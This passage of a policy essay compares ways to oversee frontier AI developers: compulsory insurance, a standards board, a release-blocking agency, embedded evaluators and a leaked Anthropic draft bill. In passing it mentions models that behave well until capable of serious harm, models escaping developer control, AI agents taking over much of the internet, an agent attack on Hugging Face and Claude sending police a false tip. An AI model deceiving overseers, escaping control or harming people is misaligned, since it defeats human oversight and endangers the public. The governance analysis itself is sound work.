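Weil proposes to solve the conflict of interest by giving the verifier a financial stake in judging the danger accurately. The law would require every frontier developer to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the developer's safety or hire experts to do it. The insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the danger and lose the customer if it exaggerated it. Officials would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay.

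Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down and wanted an honest assessment of electrical hazards. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn. But the victims of an AI cyberattack may not be the developer's customers.

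Insurance leaves developers a lot of freedom. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on liability, argues that AI companies are often best placed to find cost-effective ways of reducing risk, so the law should make harm expensive and let them choose the safeguards. This approach accepts much of the claim that developers have the skill to manage risk, but it doesn't assume they will be candid, because insurers have their own reasons to check what companies tell them.

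Relying on insurers to price AI risk fails for the largest disasters, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is $100 million, so its premium would reflect only a twentieth of the expected damage.

Weil acknowledges this limit. He would add public oversight of extreme risks and could make every developer pay a share of the damages when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American law does for nuclear reactors. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that shared liability would give developers a reason to monitor each other. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment of AI agents, protect against extreme ones too. That is plausible for the Hugging Face attack, but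 less so for a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious harm.

Insurers may not want to cover AI. Ordinary insurance works because most customers do not have accidents at the same time, but thousands of businesses now rely on models from the same few developers, so many could have losses at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that in January the company that writes standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers issued forms that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points to a lack of data on the frequency and size of AI losses, and proposes a federal database of incidents. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of accidents. Compulsory cover at a cautious price might work the same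 way, but premiums would largely be guesses at first.

### A standards body modelled on accounting

Auditors and insurers need a standard to check a company against. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (September 2026), Berkeley law professor Gadinis argues that AI lacks a written standard and a profession of auditors who verify that each company meets it. He thinks developers have already built most of the rest, including safety frameworks, system cards and testing before release, and that governments usually copy what companies have built.

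His model is international accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies founded a committee in London to write common standards, and for about 25 years they ran it as a private club. The American securities regulator then refused to recognize the committee's rules unless the committee changed. From 2001 its board members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no say over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

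Gadinis prefers a standards board to a federal agency because of a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*. By his account, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, so a president could use an agency, but not a standards board, to punish a developer he disliked or excuse one he favoured.

Tom Wheeler, a former telecommunications regulator, took the other side that month in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which emphasizes getting AI companies to make decisions in the public interest. His objection is stronger against the early accounting club than against a board whose members have cut their ties to industry. But the club reformed only because a public regulator could reject its standards. An AI board would need the same kind of pressure, which in the United States would have to come from officials who answer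 to the president.

Good standards do not guarantee honest auditors. American accounting had an independent standards board for decades before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was supposed to apply the board's standards, but Enron had paid the firm about $52 million in 2000 for auditing and consulting.

AI standards would also be much harder to write than accounting standards. Accountants can usually agree on how much cash a company has, but AI researchers have no settled test for whether a model is safe.

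### A public agency that can block a release

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposes the most direct solution. Anthropic wants the government to treat frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. The government could block or reverse a release after outside testing for the four dangers the proposal covers. An agency or a licensed private body could do the testing, so the plan could include Hadfield's regulatory markets. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan would cover models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, if the developer also met a threshold for revenue or research spending.

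This design accepts only the premise about access. Developers would supply the evidence, outsiders would interpret it, and officials would decide. It therefore demands more of government than any other design. Even the FAA's long experience did not prevent the failures over the 737 MAX, and a new AI agency would compete for staff with companies that can pay far more.

An agency with that much power can also misuse it. Amodei wants to limit the agency's power to the four dangers and protect companies from political favouritism. According to Gadinis, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release, Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI development to pause until a new cabinet agency exists, and President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Officials can already stop a model without a specialist agency, as the order that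 took Fable 5 offline in June shows. Legislators are therefore partly deciding whether to set clearer limits on that power.

By 30 November Amodei wanted the agency to have more power. Under his new proposal, as summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. The agency would act when a model reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards, rather than cap the computing power used for research. Amodei asked for a defined administrative process to keep officials from making arbitrary decisions in secret.

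Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for limits on AI capabilities, but they gave government no role and proposed no enforcement. A legislator who wanted to follow the developers' advice would have had to choose between the two plans.

### Evaluators inside the company by law

An agency can block a training run only if it knows the run is happening. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check that a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. By November Amodei wanted this in legislation, as he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of AI companies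 signed, advocated similar steps across the industry. The accord is a promise, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no penalty.

A legal right of entry for outside evaluators depends on their knowing enough to assess frontier AI developers, and METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic supports the view that they do. It doesn't depend on developers being candid, because evaluators can look for themselves. The right would matter most at companies that have never invited anyone in.

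Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. But bank supervisors don always get the problems they find fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The review found that they had not recognized how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix the faults they did find. AI evaluators working inside Anthropic could also find problems that go unfixed, unless they report to someone who can order a change.

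Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. The leading company has the most to gain from rules that slow everyone equally. Compulsory evaluators address part of this objection because they would watch the leader too, but it is still unclear who should choose them and what they should look for.

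There is also a shortage of people. METR is small, and a law would create demand for permanent teams at every frontier company at once.

### A bill drafted by a developer

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had asked what the company's June framework would look like as a bill. Anthropic (2026) had admitted in that framework that it was more confident about some parts than others.

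According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the leaked bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

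Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where an auditor who found too much pollution could lose the next year's work regardless of the terms of the current contract. Evaluators would also certify themselves. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

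There is a good case for using Anthropic's knowledge. Hashim, who dislikes the draft, thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's staff deal with all three at work. They also know from the June shutdown how a sudden government order affects customers. A judge who had to hear evidence first might have prevented the shutdown, or at least asked for a narrower order.

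The parts that drew most criticism concern courts, licences and the powers of the states, and Anthropic has no special knowledge of those. The draft would require a judge to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

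The technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) rejects the whole exercise in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calling the draft "a bad joke, and a remarkably self-serving one". He argues that it would legally permit models to put dozens of lives at risk and would let the company set its own terms while reducing the political will for stronger laws. He also points out that none of the incidents of summer 2026 would have qualified for government intervention, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the false tip Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

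The charge that the draft permits deaths is overstated. Setting a threshold for blocking a product in advance doesn't permit a company to cause harm below it, and the state laws that Stanciuc lists as overridden cover disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, not lawsuits over injuries. The numbers in the threshold came from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company has to assess, while Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could act.

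Merchant's argument is stronger on the summer's incidents, mainly because of the word "imminent." In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That damage would be far above the $1 billion threshold, but a danger six months away is hard to call imminent, so a court applying his company's draft might have refused to block a model over that risk.

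Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) still objected that a draft anchors negotiations, so legislators who started from this one would probably end up with something weaker than they could have had.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei took a noticeably different position. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. Outsiders found serious faults within days of being able to read the text, though their criticism may not have caused the change. Before the leak, only Anthropic and a few congressional offices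 could have looked for those faults. OpenAI handled this better in June by publishing its own blueprint for a federal law, which allowed *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) to review it provision by provision within about two weeks.

### The designs compared

The table omits the access premise because all seven designs share it. For authority, the table shows who would make the final decision on whether to release a model.

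| Design | Skill | Transfer | Candour | Shortfall | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | Accepts | Accepts | Partly accepts, since reports are compulsory but largely unchecked | Mostly accepts | Developer |
| Annual audits | Partly accepts | Depends on whether auditors judge the safety plan or only compliance with it | Rejects | Rejects | Developer |
| Licensed private verifiers | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects, but developers usually choose who checks them | Accepts for officials, rejects for private experts | The state, if certification is compulsory |
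| Independent standards body | Mostly accepts | Partly accepts, since standards start from company practice | Rejects | Rejects | Any regulator that enforces the standard |
| Public agency | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Agency |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly accepts | Partly accepts, since they check the company's own commitments | Rejects | Rejects | Developer, unless an agency can act on the findings |
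| Compulsory insurance | Accepts for choosing safeguards, rejects for judging risk | Partly accepts | Rejects | Accepts for officials, rejects for insurers | Developer, if an insurer will cover it |
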